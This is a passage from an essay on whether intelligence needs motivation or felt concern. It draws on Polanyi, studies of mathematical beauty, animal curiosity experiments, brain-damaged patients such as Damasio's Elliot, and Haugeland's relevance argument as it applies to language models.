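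Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, divided scientific value into accuracy, importance to the system of science, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. More of one can make up for less of another. Physics, for example, studies duller things than biology does, but with greater accuracy and wider theories. Intrinsic interest comes from outside science, since people were curious about animals long before there were biologists. Trading off the three values resembles the weighted sums that programs use, except that Polanyi didn't think anyone could write down the weights.

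His case for passion amounts to the following argument:

1. No rule that anyone can state determines which facts matter to science.
2. Scientists nevertheless manage to pick out facts that matter.
3. So something other than a rule does the picking.
4. That something is passion.

Polanyi supported the first claim with a puzzle from Plato, which *Process, Insight, and Empirical Method* (Hosinski, 1983) explains. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it. Yet scientists recognise good problems before they know the answers. They also decide which anomalies to ignore, because chasing every one would leave too little time for other work. Argon is heavier than potassium but comes before it in the periodic table, which contradicted the rule of ordering elements by weight, and chemists rightly kept the table anyway.

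The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because a person who can't state a rule may still be following one. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that he could ride a bicycle without being able to tell anyone how he kept his balance. But he gave the rule for this in *Personal Knowledge*. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists roughly follow this rule without knowing it.

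The fourth step has a similar gap, because even if no rule did the picking, perception or habit might do it without passion. Plato's puzzle can also be answered without appealing to passion. Someone who has seen many problems can learn what the fruitful ones had in common and look for it in a new problem, without knowing the solution. Gangloff's weights do this to some extent, though no mathematician ever reported using them. They predict the choices imperfectly, so a defender of Polanyi could say that passion accounts for the rest, but a better formula might also account for it.

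Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program that produces theorems, whether it will ever produce an interesting one. This is a limit on predicting what programs will produce, not on judging theorems, so it does not support the first claim. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a theorem that mentions the number 7, even though a 7 is easy to recognise.

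Passion also has a poor record as a guide to what is true. Polanyi's main example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler was ecstatic about his third law, a correct and very important result which says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. But he was also delighted with his earlier, false theory that the spacing of the planets came from the five regular solids, nested inside one another. According to Jha, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought Polanyi's appeals to what nobody can specify were a refuge of ignorance when it came to telling real discoveries from abortive ones. Polanyi accepted that passions can be wrong, but then something else has to show which ones are right.

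His argument about persistence is stronger. Hosinski quotes him as saying that scientists get through months of failed experiments because of "a fascination which will take beating after beating". A selection criterion can rank a problem first without motivating anyone to spend a year on it. But this argument is about what motivates people, and a computer can keep searching for months without any fascination.

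### What happens when mathematicians see beauty

Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to study these feelings without relying only on the accounts of a few famous people. In *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (2014), Zeki, Romaya and colleagues asked 15 mathematicians, aged 22 to 32, to rate 60 formulas from −5 (ugly) to 5 (beautiful). Two or three weeks later, the mathematicians rated the same formulas again in a brain scanner, this time as ugly, neutral or beautiful. Afterwards they reported how well they understood each one.

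The mathematicians most consistently chose Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, as beautiful. The more beautiful they found a formula, the more activity there was in part of the medial orbito-frontal cortex, an area above the eyes that also responds to beautiful music and pictures. This relationship remained after Zeki and colleagues accounted statistically for how well the mathematicians understood the formulas. Even in the 333 cases where a mathematician claimed a profound understanding of a formula, the ratings were 205 beautiful, 97 neutral and 31 ugly.

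All 14 participants who answered a question about pleasure said that a beautiful equation gave them pleasure, happiness or satisfaction, so the feeling Poincaré described seems to be real and common. The brain data add only limited support. The main result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the same brain area responds to many other pleasures, including a preferred drink. The area was also less active when participants viewed formulas than when they viewed a blank screen, although beautiful formulas reduced its activity less. More importantly, Zeki and colleagues didn't ask which formulas people would want to work on, so the study can't show that the feeling guides research.

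The ratings also give reason to doubt Poincaré's claim that the useful combinations are the most beautiful. The worst-rated formula was an infinite series for 1/π by Srinivasa Ramanujan. It contains arbitrary-looking numbers like 1,103 and 26,390, but its first term gives π correctly to six decimal places, and each further term adds about eight digits. Bill Gosper used it in 1985 to calculate more than 17 million digits of π. Poincaré could reply that the theory behind the series is beautiful even if the formula isn't.

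Another low-rated formula was about 1,729, the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hardy once told Ramanujan that he had come in a taxi with this number, and that it seemed rather dull. Ramanujan replied that it was very interesting because of this property. Hardy would probably still not have called the fact serious, but mathematicians have enjoyed it ever since.

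Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein studied proofs instead of formulas. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), they asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well 80 adjectives described it. The adjectives fell into four main groups, which Inglis and Aberdein called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. How simple the mathematicians rated a proof had very little to do with how beautiful they rated it, even though mathematicians often say they love simplicity. A program that rewards simple proofs therefore doesn't necessarily reward beautiful ones.

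Each person in that study had a different proof in mind, so it showed which words tend to describe the same proof, but not whether mathematicians agree about a proof. In a follow-up, Inglis and Aberdein gave a group of mathematicians the same proof and found widespread disagreement on all four qualities. Individuals can disagree this much even when groups share a taste, as the groups in Gangloff's data do.

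"Interesting" seems to have several meanings too. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti planned a survey asking geometers to recall when they called a theorem interesting, name theorems they find interesting, and give at least five adjectives to explain why. By 2026, Quaresma and Graziani were using six dimensions to describe interest in geometric theorems.

### Interest as an emotion

The psychologist Paul Silvia treats interest as an emotion that depends on quickly judging that something is new or complex and that we can cope with it, which usually means we expect to understand it. Something new that we can't hope to understand is confusing, and something we understand completely is boring. In one of his experiments, everyone read the same obscure poem, and the people who got a hint about its meaning found it more interesting.

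Silvia's account resembles the criteria based on learning progress, except that a person feels interested before doing any of the learning. If Silvia is right, interest may be a low-effort way to forecast whether we will learn something. He hasn't shown that this forecast is accurate in research mathematics, where understanding a problem may take years.

Silvia also distinguishes interest from enjoyment. A disturbing painting can be interesting and unpleasant, and an old favourite can be pleasant without making anyone curious. Mathematicians' lasting admiration for Euclid's theorem would count as enjoyment. Zeki and colleagues may therefore have measured the wrong feeling for explaining how mathematicians choose problems.

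Mathematicians must choose problems by more than novelty and coping, because a good crossword offers both. These two criteria don't distinguish Hardy's puzzle about cubes of digits from a serious theorem. A program could also estimate both and multiply them without feeling anything. In people, emotion may turn the estimate into action, and studies of patients with damaged emotions offer evidence on whether people could choose without it.

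### The functions that horrified Hermite

Feelings can also steer mathematicians away from good ideas. A function is continuous if its graph is an unbroken curve. Such a curve can have a corner, where it has no single slope, but for much of the 19th century most mathematicians assumed that it had a slope almost everywhere. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function whose graph has no slope at any point.

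Teiji Takagi published a simpler example in 1903, a curve made by adding together infinitely many zigzags. The first has peaks 1/2 high and a slope that is always 1 or −1. Each later zigzag is half as high and half as wide as the one before, so its slopes are also 1 and −1. The heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the curve settles into a definite, unbroken shape. But each new zigzag changes the slope at a typical point by 1, up or down, so the slope never settles on a value.

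Charles Hermite, one of the leading French mathematicians of the time, wrote to his colleague Thomas Stieltjes in 1893 that he turned away in "fright and horror" from such functions, which he called a lamentable plague. In another chapter of *Science and Method*, Poincaré complained that people invented them just to find fault with their predecessors' reasoning, and predicted that nothing more would ever come of them.

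Hermite was wrong to dismiss continuous functions that have no slope anywhere. In the 1920s, Norbert Wiener developed the mathematics of Brownian motion, the jittery movement of a tiny particle in water. In his model, the path is continuous but, with probability 1, has no slope at any moment. Physicists and financial analysts now use such paths all the time. In 1931, Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz each proved that, in a precise sense, most continuous functions have no slope anywhere, so the smooth functions Hermite preferred are the exceptions.

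This was not because Hermite had bad taste in general, since he also chose a problem whose solution turned out to be useful well beyond the original question. In 1873 he proved that e is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Nine years later Ferdinand von Lindemann extended his method to π, which settled an ancient question by showing that one cannot square the circle with ruler and compass.

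If Poincaré's theory is right, it may explain the mistake. A sense of beauty that keeps ugly combinations out of awareness would also keep out useful ones that look ugly. Someone with Hermite's taste would rarely think of a function without slopes, and would have little wish to study one that somebody else had thought of.

### Training or convention?

Taste in mathematics is learned. Zeki and colleagues also showed their formulas to 12 non-mathematicians, who reported no understanding in about 90% of cases. Nine of the 12 said they had no emotional response to beautiful equations. In a follow-up, *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, Zeki's group called mathematical beauty the most extreme example of an aesthetic experience that depends on culture and learning.

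But a taste that people learn can still be accurate. Doctors have to learn to recognise measles, even though it is a real disease and not a convention. The test of mathematicians' taste is whether it predicts anything they don't control. The amount of research on a topic is a poor test, because mathematicians work on topics they find beautiful, and the theorems they prove then make those topics look fruitful. If everyone had admired refactorable numbers for a century, there would be a large theory of them by now, but it might not help with anything else.

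Unexpected connections are a better test, because mathematicians can't make them true by agreeing on them. Poincaré's transformations were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, whatever anyone thought of them. Lindemann adapted Hermite's proof about e to π, and admiring the proof wouldn't have made that work. But people picked out these successes afterwards, so the examples can't show how often taste succeeds. To measure that, someone would have to record how mathematicians feel about new ideas, wait a few decades, and count the failures as well as the successes.

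Convention probably explains some of the rest, such as which styles of proof a generation finds elegant. But taste is more than convention. Poincaré was wrong about functions without slopes because his prediction about what would come of them failed, not just because fashions changed.

Taste is most plausibly a predictor that mathematicians train on the mathematics they know, mixed with some habits they pick up from each other. Hermite had spent his life with smooth functions, and his taste worked well on them. It failed on a kind of function he had hardly encountered, much as Gangloff's weights failed on Metamath's elementary named rules. Weierstrass and Wiener could study such functions without finding them beautiful, because Weierstrass wanted to know which theorems really followed from continuity and Wiener wanted to describe a moving particle.

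## Motivation in animals and in patients with brain damage

Nobody can remove a mathematician's curiosity to test whether her judgment depends on it. Experimenters can come closer with animals, by adding or removing a reward. Brain damage also sometimes takes away a person's drive or emotions while leaving much of the rest of the mind intact.

### Working for nothing

In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer left a mechanical puzzle in the cages of four rhesus monkeys. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover. There was nothing underneath. Four other monkeys got the same parts already unfastened. After twelve days, the first group usually opened the puzzle within a minute and did far better than the second. When the researchers then put food under the cover, the trained monkeys made more mistakes than before.

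Robert Butler found in 1953 that monkeys would also work for a view. He kept a monkey in a closed box with two panels of different colours. If it pushed the correct one, it could look out at the laboratory for half a minute. The monkeys learned which colour to push with no other reward. A photograph caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* adds that a toy train was a stronger incentive for such a monkey than a bowl of fruit, so the monkeys weren't just checking for food.

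These monkeys had motivation in the sense used here, because they started on the puzzle without a prompt and kept at it. Their preference also wasn't derived from anyone else's choices or instructions, since it came from natural selection. But calling the preference a drive doesn't explain it. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, point out that researchers who counted curiosity as a basic drive effectively gave up on finding its direct cause. A monkey at a window may also assume that what it sees could be useful. It can't tell us, and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1972) warned that an animal's preference for one sight over another doesn't reveal the reason.

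### Paying for useless news

One way around this problem is to offer information that can't be useful. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015), monkeys chose between two gambles on a screen. Each gave a 50% chance of a drink, which arrived 2.25 seconds after the choice. With one gamble, a signal immediately showed whether the monkey had won, while with the other the signal was unrelated to the outcome and the monkey had to wait to find out. Knowing early didn't bring the drink sooner or make it larger. In a University of Rochester account, Hayden compared the choice to buying a scratch card instead of a ticket for a draw after the evening news.

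The monkeys preferred to know, so the researchers varied the size of the drinks and found that they would give up about 25% of the prize for the information. For example, if the uninformative gamble offered a 50% chance of 400 microlitres of water, a monkey would accept an informative gamble with the same chance of about 300 microlitres. This would reduce its average drink from 200 microlitres to about 150, so it would give up about 50 microlitres per choice for information it couldn't use.

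Mice do something similar. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports with the same chance of water. At one port, a smell revealed whether water was coming, and the mice chose that port 78% of the time. They still preferred it when it gave less water, up to a difference of about 4 to 6 microlitres.

But these animals may want good news rather than knowledge. A signal that water is coming may be pleasant in itself, and it may please a thirsty animal more than the opposite signal disappoints it. Experiments with pigeons make this explanation hard to dismiss. Kidd and Hayden describe pigeons that chose an option giving two food pellets on average over one giving three, but only if the option with less food came with a signal showing whether food was coming. This resembles the behavior of a gambler who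 loves the moment of winning, which few people would call a desire for knowledge.

Monkeys also gave up more for the news when the prize was larger. How much they wanted to know therefore depended on what they stood to gain, which gives some support to the claim about stakes. The support would be stronger if animals lost interest in information unrelated to food, water or danger, but Harlow's puzzle suggests that they don't.

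Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, removed the prize. Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game in which each of two buttons made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. In the first experiment, one button's puppet always appeared in nearly the same place, while the other's appeared with some scatter around a place that shifted after every five presses. In the second experiment, the monkeys chose between a moderately scattered puppet and one that appeared at random. They also played with the puppets hidden, to give a baseline for their existing preferences for certain colours or sides of the screen.

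| | Chose the moderately scattered button, puppets hidden | Chose it, puppets visible |
|---|---|---|
| Against the predictable puppet (8 monkeys) | 47.5% | 57.1% |
| Against the random puppet (5 monkeys) | 46.4% | 59.9% |

This is the behavior expected of an agent that seeks learning progress, but the effect is modest. With the puppets visible in the first experiment, the estimated preference was 57.3%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 69%, so only the comparison with the baseline shows that the puppets mattered. Response times give clearer evidence. Monkeys that pressed the same button twice in a row took less than half as long to return to the moderately scattered puppet as to the predictable one. They also slowed down in later trials and sessions, possibly because they were losing interest in the game.

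People show the same preference for the middle range. In a 2012 experiment by Kidd and colleagues, seven- and eight-month-old babies were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. In another study that Kidd and Hayden review, adults were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't sure.

Seeking information doesn't require much of a mind, though. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells. On a new patch, it searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then abruptly sets off in a new direction. Kidd and Hayden explain that the worm weighs information about food as well as the food itself, and that three nerve cells could plausibly carry out this search. The animal experiments are good evidence that animals can be motivated to explore without outside rewards, and that this motivation can direct learning. But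 they are very weak evidence that animals feel concern, because a very small circuit can produce similar behaviour.

### Clever or just keen?

If motivated animals explore more, they will also solve more problems, and an observer can easily mistake their motivation for intelligence. In *A problem with problem solving*, van Horik and Madden (2016) tested for this with 200 pheasant chicks, which they raised themselves so that all the birds had similar experience.

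Each chick entered a test chamber alone and found one mealworm lying in the open and another inside a device. In the first task the chick had to peck the lid off an upturned plastic glass, and in the second it had to tip the whole glass over. Seven weeks later, 100 of the birds got a third task, a dish with a lid they could remove by a wire loop or a matchstick. The chicks had two minutes per trial and saw each device twice. How quickly a bird took the worm in the open measured its willingness to approach, and the number of pecks at the device measured its persistence.

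van Horik and Madden reasoned that clever birds should succeed at different kinds of task, get more efficient with practice, and stick to a method that had worked. The successful birds did none of these things. Their success carried over between the two glass tasks but not to the dish. They did approach faster and peck more than the unsuccessful birds.

Persistence can produce success without understanding. Suppose each peck has a 2% chance of knocking the lid off. A chick that gives up after 10 pecks succeeds 18% of the time, and one that keeps going for 50 succeeds 64% of the time. An observer who counted successes would rank the second chick far above the first, although they are equally good at pecking.

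The pheasants wanted the worm and weren't just pecking at anything that moved. When the glass they could tip over was empty, only 2 of the 20 birds that had taken the free worm tipped it. On the first trial of the lid task, which had a worm inside, half of the 184 birds that took the free worm also got the one inside.

Two trials give a bird little chance to improve, however, so a slow learner would look the same as a bird that wasn't learning. The tasks also favoured persistence, because almost any vigorous pecking might work. A problem in which most moves make things worse would reward a bird that chose its moves well. The title of *Motivation, accuracy and positive feedback through experience explain innovative problem solving* indicates that motivation was one of several factors in great tits' problem solving.

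Low motivation can also be mistaken for low ability in wild animals. Van Horik and Madden list earlier experiments in which only 15% of 62 hyenas and 10% of 135 meerkats solved a problem. Many of the others may have lacked motivation rather than ability. Among vervet monkeys, 32% succeeded in one wild population, compared with 7% in groups that had very little contact with people.

An orangutan's inclination to explore can depend greatly on its circumstances. In 2015 Sofia Forss and colleagues reported that wild orangutans mostly kept away from unfamiliar objects, while orangutans in zoos quickly approached and handled them. Both groups are the same kind of ape and presumably have similar abilities. But a strange object in the forest might be dangerous, and examining it takes time away from finding food. A zoo orangutan has regular meals, no predators and plenty of spare time.

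The orangutans with the most to lose explored the least, which counts against the idea that having more at stake makes a creature inquire more. Stakes may still explain why orangutans are curious at all, since curious ancestors may have survived better, but danger seems to suppress curiosity from day to day. Mathematicians have usually worked in relative safety, in conditions closer to those of the zoo than the wild.

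### What the rats knew

A lack of motivation can also hide what an animal has learned. In the classic experiment, published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on.

The rats that always got food made steadily fewer wrong turns, and the rats that never got any improved only a little. The third group did about as well as the unrewarded one for ten days. The day after its rats first found food, they made far fewer errors, and they soon did at least as well as the rats that had always got food. One meal couldn't have taught them the whole route, so they must have learned much of it while wandering the maze without food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

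A tester who stopped on the tenth day would have concluded that Tolman and Honzik's rats were slow, but the rats knew more than their performance suggested. The persistent pheasants, by contrast, may have looked more capable than they were.

The experiment shows that an animal can learn a route without wanting what lies at the end of it, but the rats may still have been motivated. They lacked only a food reward. They moved around the maze under their own power, possibly out of curiosity, as Harlow's monkeys did, and being lifted out at the end may also have been a small reward. Testing whether an animal can learn with no motivation at all would require a rat that doesn't care where it goes, and that rat would probably sit still and see very little of the maze.

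### Lions count rivals

Animals also use numbers. Karen McComb, Craig Packer and Anne Pusey showed in 1994 that lionesses compare the size of their own group with that of their opponents when deciding whether to fight. They played recorded roars of unfamiliar females to prides in the Serengeti, sometimes from one lioness and sometimes from three. The residents were less likely to approach when they heard three, and more cautious if they did approach. They were bolder when more of their own adults were present.

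A lioness who compares numbers wrongly could die, so the ability clearly helps protect something she can lose. This is good evidence that stakes explain why some animals attend to some numbers. But an animal that has the ability can also use it for other ends. In 1998 Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace reported that two rhesus monkeys had learned to earn food by touching pictures of one to four objects in increasing order. The pictures varied in size, shape and colour, so the monkeys couldn't rely on those. The monkeys then did well with pictures of five to nine objects, which they had not been trained to order.

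Most animals compare larger numbers only approximately, and the comparison gets harder as the ratio between the numbers approaches one. They can easily tell one from three but find it very hard to tell 13 from 14. A creature with only this sense of number couldn't notice that 13 is prime while 12 has six divisors and 14 has four, because it would have trouble telling the three numbers apart.

There seems to be no evidence that any animal pursues a fact about numbers for its own sake. The closest may be a 2007 experiment by Cantlon and Brannon. Monkeys saw a sample picture and chose between two others, one that matched it in number and one that matched it in something else, such as colour or shape. They got a reward for either choice. They often chose the number match, especially when the other picture's number was very different from the sample's. So monkeys notice number without being forced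 to, but these monkeys were working for a reward, and none of them tried to find out more about number.

A version of Iki and colleagues' game could test this. One button might produce dots that always settle into equal rows, and another dots that sometimes leave one over, according to a pattern that a monkey could discover. If monkeys favoured the second button without a reward, and the preference disappeared when the dots followed no pattern, that would be initial evidence. So far, the animal evidence supports motivation to explore puzzles, places and events, but only people are known to have wondered why no refactorable number is perfect.

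### Elliot's afternoon

In people, the best-known evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose book *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes a patient he called Elliot. Elliot had been a good husband and a successful businessman. Surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with damaged tissue from the frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well on tests of intelligence, memory and reasoning. He could also list sensible ways to deal with an awkward social situation and predict the consequences of each.

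But Elliot couldn't manage his life. At work, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put his savings into ventures that friends warned him against, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Damasio noticed that Elliot described all this without distress, and Elliot himself said that subjects that used to move him no longer did.

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice to the bodily reaction that followed, such as a tightening of the stomach. The next time the option comes up, the reaction or a trace of it returns and marks the option as bad before deliberate reasoning starts, which leaves fewer options to think about. Without such markers, Elliot had to weigh every way of sorting the documents, and he didn't sense that an afternoon was too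 long to spend on the question.

Damasio's hypothesis is close to Poincaré's theory that a feeling for beauty screens out useless combinations, and Damasio quotes Poincaré in support. Elliot's troubles show how badly things go when someone can generate options but can't select among them. They support the claim that intelligence needs a selection criterion, at least if "intelligence" includes running one's own life. It is less clear that he lacked felt concern, or that this caused his troubles, because the brain tissue removed in surgery may have had several functions. Damasio also allowed that markers can work unconsciously, so even if his hypothesis is right, the person may not feel whatever does the selecting.

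### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group used a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to look for the markers. A player starts with a loan of play money and takes cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
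| Losses over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

The decks with the larger wins lose $25 per card on average, and the others gain $25. Players don't know this, or how long the game will last.

In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported how ten healthy people and six patients with damage like Elliot's played 100 cards. The researchers measured how much the players sweated before each choice. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked the players what they knew and felt about the game.

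The healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck while they still said they had no idea what was going on. They also began to avoid those decks. By about the 50th card they had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier, and by about the 80th, seven of the ten could explain why. The patients showed no such reaction before choosing. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does.

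Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this conclusion in 2004. They suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal everything the players knew, since someone asked to describe the game may not mention a suspicion about deck B. So they had people play the same game and asked much more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and how much they expected to win or lose with it. When players chose well, their answers nearly always showed that they knew enough to do so, which meant that an unconscious signal wasn't needed to explain their choices.

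Maia and McClelland's result doesn't explain why the patients did badly, but the order of the cards might. The first cards from decks A and B bring larger wins, and the heavy losses come later, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses showed up early, and patients with this kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble changing their minds rather than lack bodily warnings.

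The sweating is ambiguous too, because it might reflect excitement about large sums rather than a warning. Decks A and B have larger wins and losses as well as worse results. When another group changed the game in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger amounts, players sweated more before choosing from them.

The gambling task is therefore weak evidence that feelings or bodily signals determine what people choose. Still, three patients could say which decks were bad and kept choosing them. A person can know what is best without acting on it, and motivation is a natural name for what connects the knowledge to the action. However, the patients would have behaved the same way if they had stuck with an initial preference for those decks.

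### Patients who answer but don't begin

A much rarer condition gives more direct evidence about motivation. In the early 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane began to describe patients with *loss of self-activation*, usually after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help start actions. Left alone, these patients might sit or lie for hours without doing anything. They weren't paralysed or asleep, and they didn't seem sad. When asked what they had been thinking about, they often answered that they had been thinking about nothing.

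The patients did a task if somebody gave them one. Many scored normally on intelligence tests, and they could hold a sensible conversation as long as the other person kept it going. Laplane and a colleague described a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move. Some patients filled the time by counting silently, over and over, apparently with no interest in the numbers.

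Liane Schmidt and colleagues examined 13 such patients in 2008. In one task, the researchers told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip, and they managed about as well as other people. In another, squeezing harder won them a larger share of a sum of money, which varied between trials. Healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums. The patients hardly adjusted their grip to the money, although their skin still reacted more to larger sums. They seemed to register that more money was better without this making them try harder.

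So a selection criterion can survive when motivation is largely gone. This is the strongest evidence in the section that the two are separate, and it matches the patient imagined at the start, who could reason through a doctor's problem but begin nothing herself. Solving assigned problems doesn't seem to require self-started motivation, but people very probably need it to find problems, because someone who thinks about nothing unless asked won't wonder whether a conjecture might be false.

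Two things limit the conclusion. First, these patients had grown up with normal curiosity and acquired their vocabulary, arithmetic and common sense before the damage. A child with the same condition from birth might never learn enough to do well on a test. Second, an intelligence test lasts an hour or two, and an examiner supplies a new question every few minutes. Nobody has asked such a patient to work on one hard problem for a year, and it's difficult to see how the patient could continue without constant prompting.

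How much this matters also depends on what counts as motivation. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) include motivation among four properties that together make an agent intelligent, but they also write that an uncaring program that only does as instructed could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They apparently count a goal supplied by somebody else as motivation. By that standard, the man with the lawnmower had motivation as soon as his son spoke, but by the standard used here he didn't, because the preference he acted on was his son's and lasted only as long as the instruction.

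### Sutskever and the man who couldn't choose his socks

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a case of this kind in a November 2025 interview about AI with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this suggested that emotions help make people effective agents, and may work as something like a *value function*.

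A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well things will turn out. Suppose a system is 1,000 steps into a proof and puts its chance of success at 30%. It then finds that a lemma it was relying on is false, and its estimate drops to 2%. It can abandon the approach at once. A system that learns only from the final result would have to continue to the end before finding out that the approach had failed.

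Sutskever was cautious about the comparison and said that machine learning did not yet have a very good analogy for emotion. The man he described resembles Elliot more than Laplane's patients. Elliot started plenty of things but couldn't tell which were worth finishing. A better value function might fix that kind of failure. It would not help a patient who stands still with his hands on a lawnmower, because Schmidt's patients could apparently still tell a large reward from a small one.

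A value function is also just a selection criterion that ranks situations. A chess program has one, its score for each position, and it doesn't feel anything. If emotions help people by supplying such estimates, an AI system needs the estimates, but Elliot's case provides little evidence about whether it also needs the emotions. Sutskever's argument therefore supports the weakest of the four claims much better than it supports felt concern.

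He also traced people's values to the fairly simple emotions that evolution gave them. He thought these emotions were useful in so many situations, including ones our ancestors never met, because they were simple. They can still go wrong when circumstances change, as hunger does for people surrounded by cheap food. Researchers face this trade-off when they build a value function for mathematics. An estimate trained closely on past proofs may be accurate for familiar problems but fail on strange ones, as Hermite's taste did. A simple liking for whatever is partly understood would be less accurate but might still work on a kind of function nobody has seen before.

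## Arguments that intelligence requires caring, and the replies

Elliot and the patients who couldn't start anything on their own show what else people lose when they lose their emotions or their drive. These cases can't show that every intelligent system needs emotions or drive, because a machine might do the same job in another way. But some philosophers and scientists argue that anything intelligent has to care, whatever it is made of. Their arguments start from how a reader picks out relevant facts, what makes someone a scientist, what a living thing needs, or what the word "intelligence" means.

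### The box in the pen

The philosopher John Haugeland made the argument from relevance in his article "Understanding Natural Language" (1979). He drew on his teacher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s.

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a program could translate the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a playpen or a fountain pen, and most languages have different words for the two. Haugeland and Pagondiotis explain why this is hard in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview. A human translator knows that a typical box doesn't fit inside a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens too, but it would also store their colours, prices and materials, and it would have to work out that size is what matters. If it had 1,000 such facts and looked for a set of three that settled the question, it would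 have about 166 million sets to check. The preceding sentence can also change the answer. After "They never found the microfilm", the box may well be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

The argument goes like this:

1. To understand what people say, a system must pick out the few relevant facts from everything it knows.
2. It can't do this by checking every combination of facts, because there are too many.
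3. Only a being to which things matter can narrow down the facts before it starts checking.
4. So only a being to which things matter can understand what people say.

If this argument worked, it would show that intelligence requires stakes, because Dreyfus and Haugeland had in mind beings with a body or a self that can be harmed. Dreyfus suggested in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that detached reasoning may derive from more involved kinds of intelligence and depend on their guidance. In 2007 he still thought that a program would need a model of a body much like ours, with its needs, pleasures and pains.

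The best reply is that language models, which have no such body and no evident stakes, now understand such sentences well enough to pass the tests. One of Haugeland's examples was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reports that ChatGPT correctly takes the raincoat to be the wet thing and explains why the sentence would make little sense otherwise. Researchers used to test this ability with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which has pairs of sentences where changing one word changes what "it" refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Lemelin notes that even the long-standing critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis now accept that language models have beaten the challenge.

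These models use a mechanism called attention to determine what is relevant. To interpret "pen", the model gives each word in the text a score. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total to get weights that add up to 1. If "microfilm" scores 2, "box" scores 1 and "never" scores 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so "microfilm" most affects how the model interprets "pen". The model learned to assign these scores by predicting words in a huge amount of text.

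This selection criterion does the narrowing that, according to the third premise, only beings to which things matter can do. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that attention can pick out what is relevant, but objects that the model only calculates relevance and doesn't care about it. He may be right, but that would mean a system can pick out relevant facts without caring. Haugeland himself said in his interview with Pagondiotis that he didn't know whether any argument showed the problem to be unsolvable in principle.

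Someone who thinks intelligence requires caring can answer that a language model's sense of relevance comes from people, because people wrote the text it learned from and they write about what matters to them. This is true, and it means the model's criterion for relevance is derived from human concerns, much as a criterion for interesting mathematics could be fitted to mathematicians' choices. But this only shows that somebody had to care at some point, which doesn't establish that the system itself must care.

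Even that weaker claim isn't true of every task. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than the best human players. A Go position often has more than 200 legal moves, and the program learned to concentrate on a few. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and people chose winning as the goal. Everyday conversation is largely about what people want, so it is hard to see how a system could learn what is relevant there without learning from people.

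### Can a machine get the joke?

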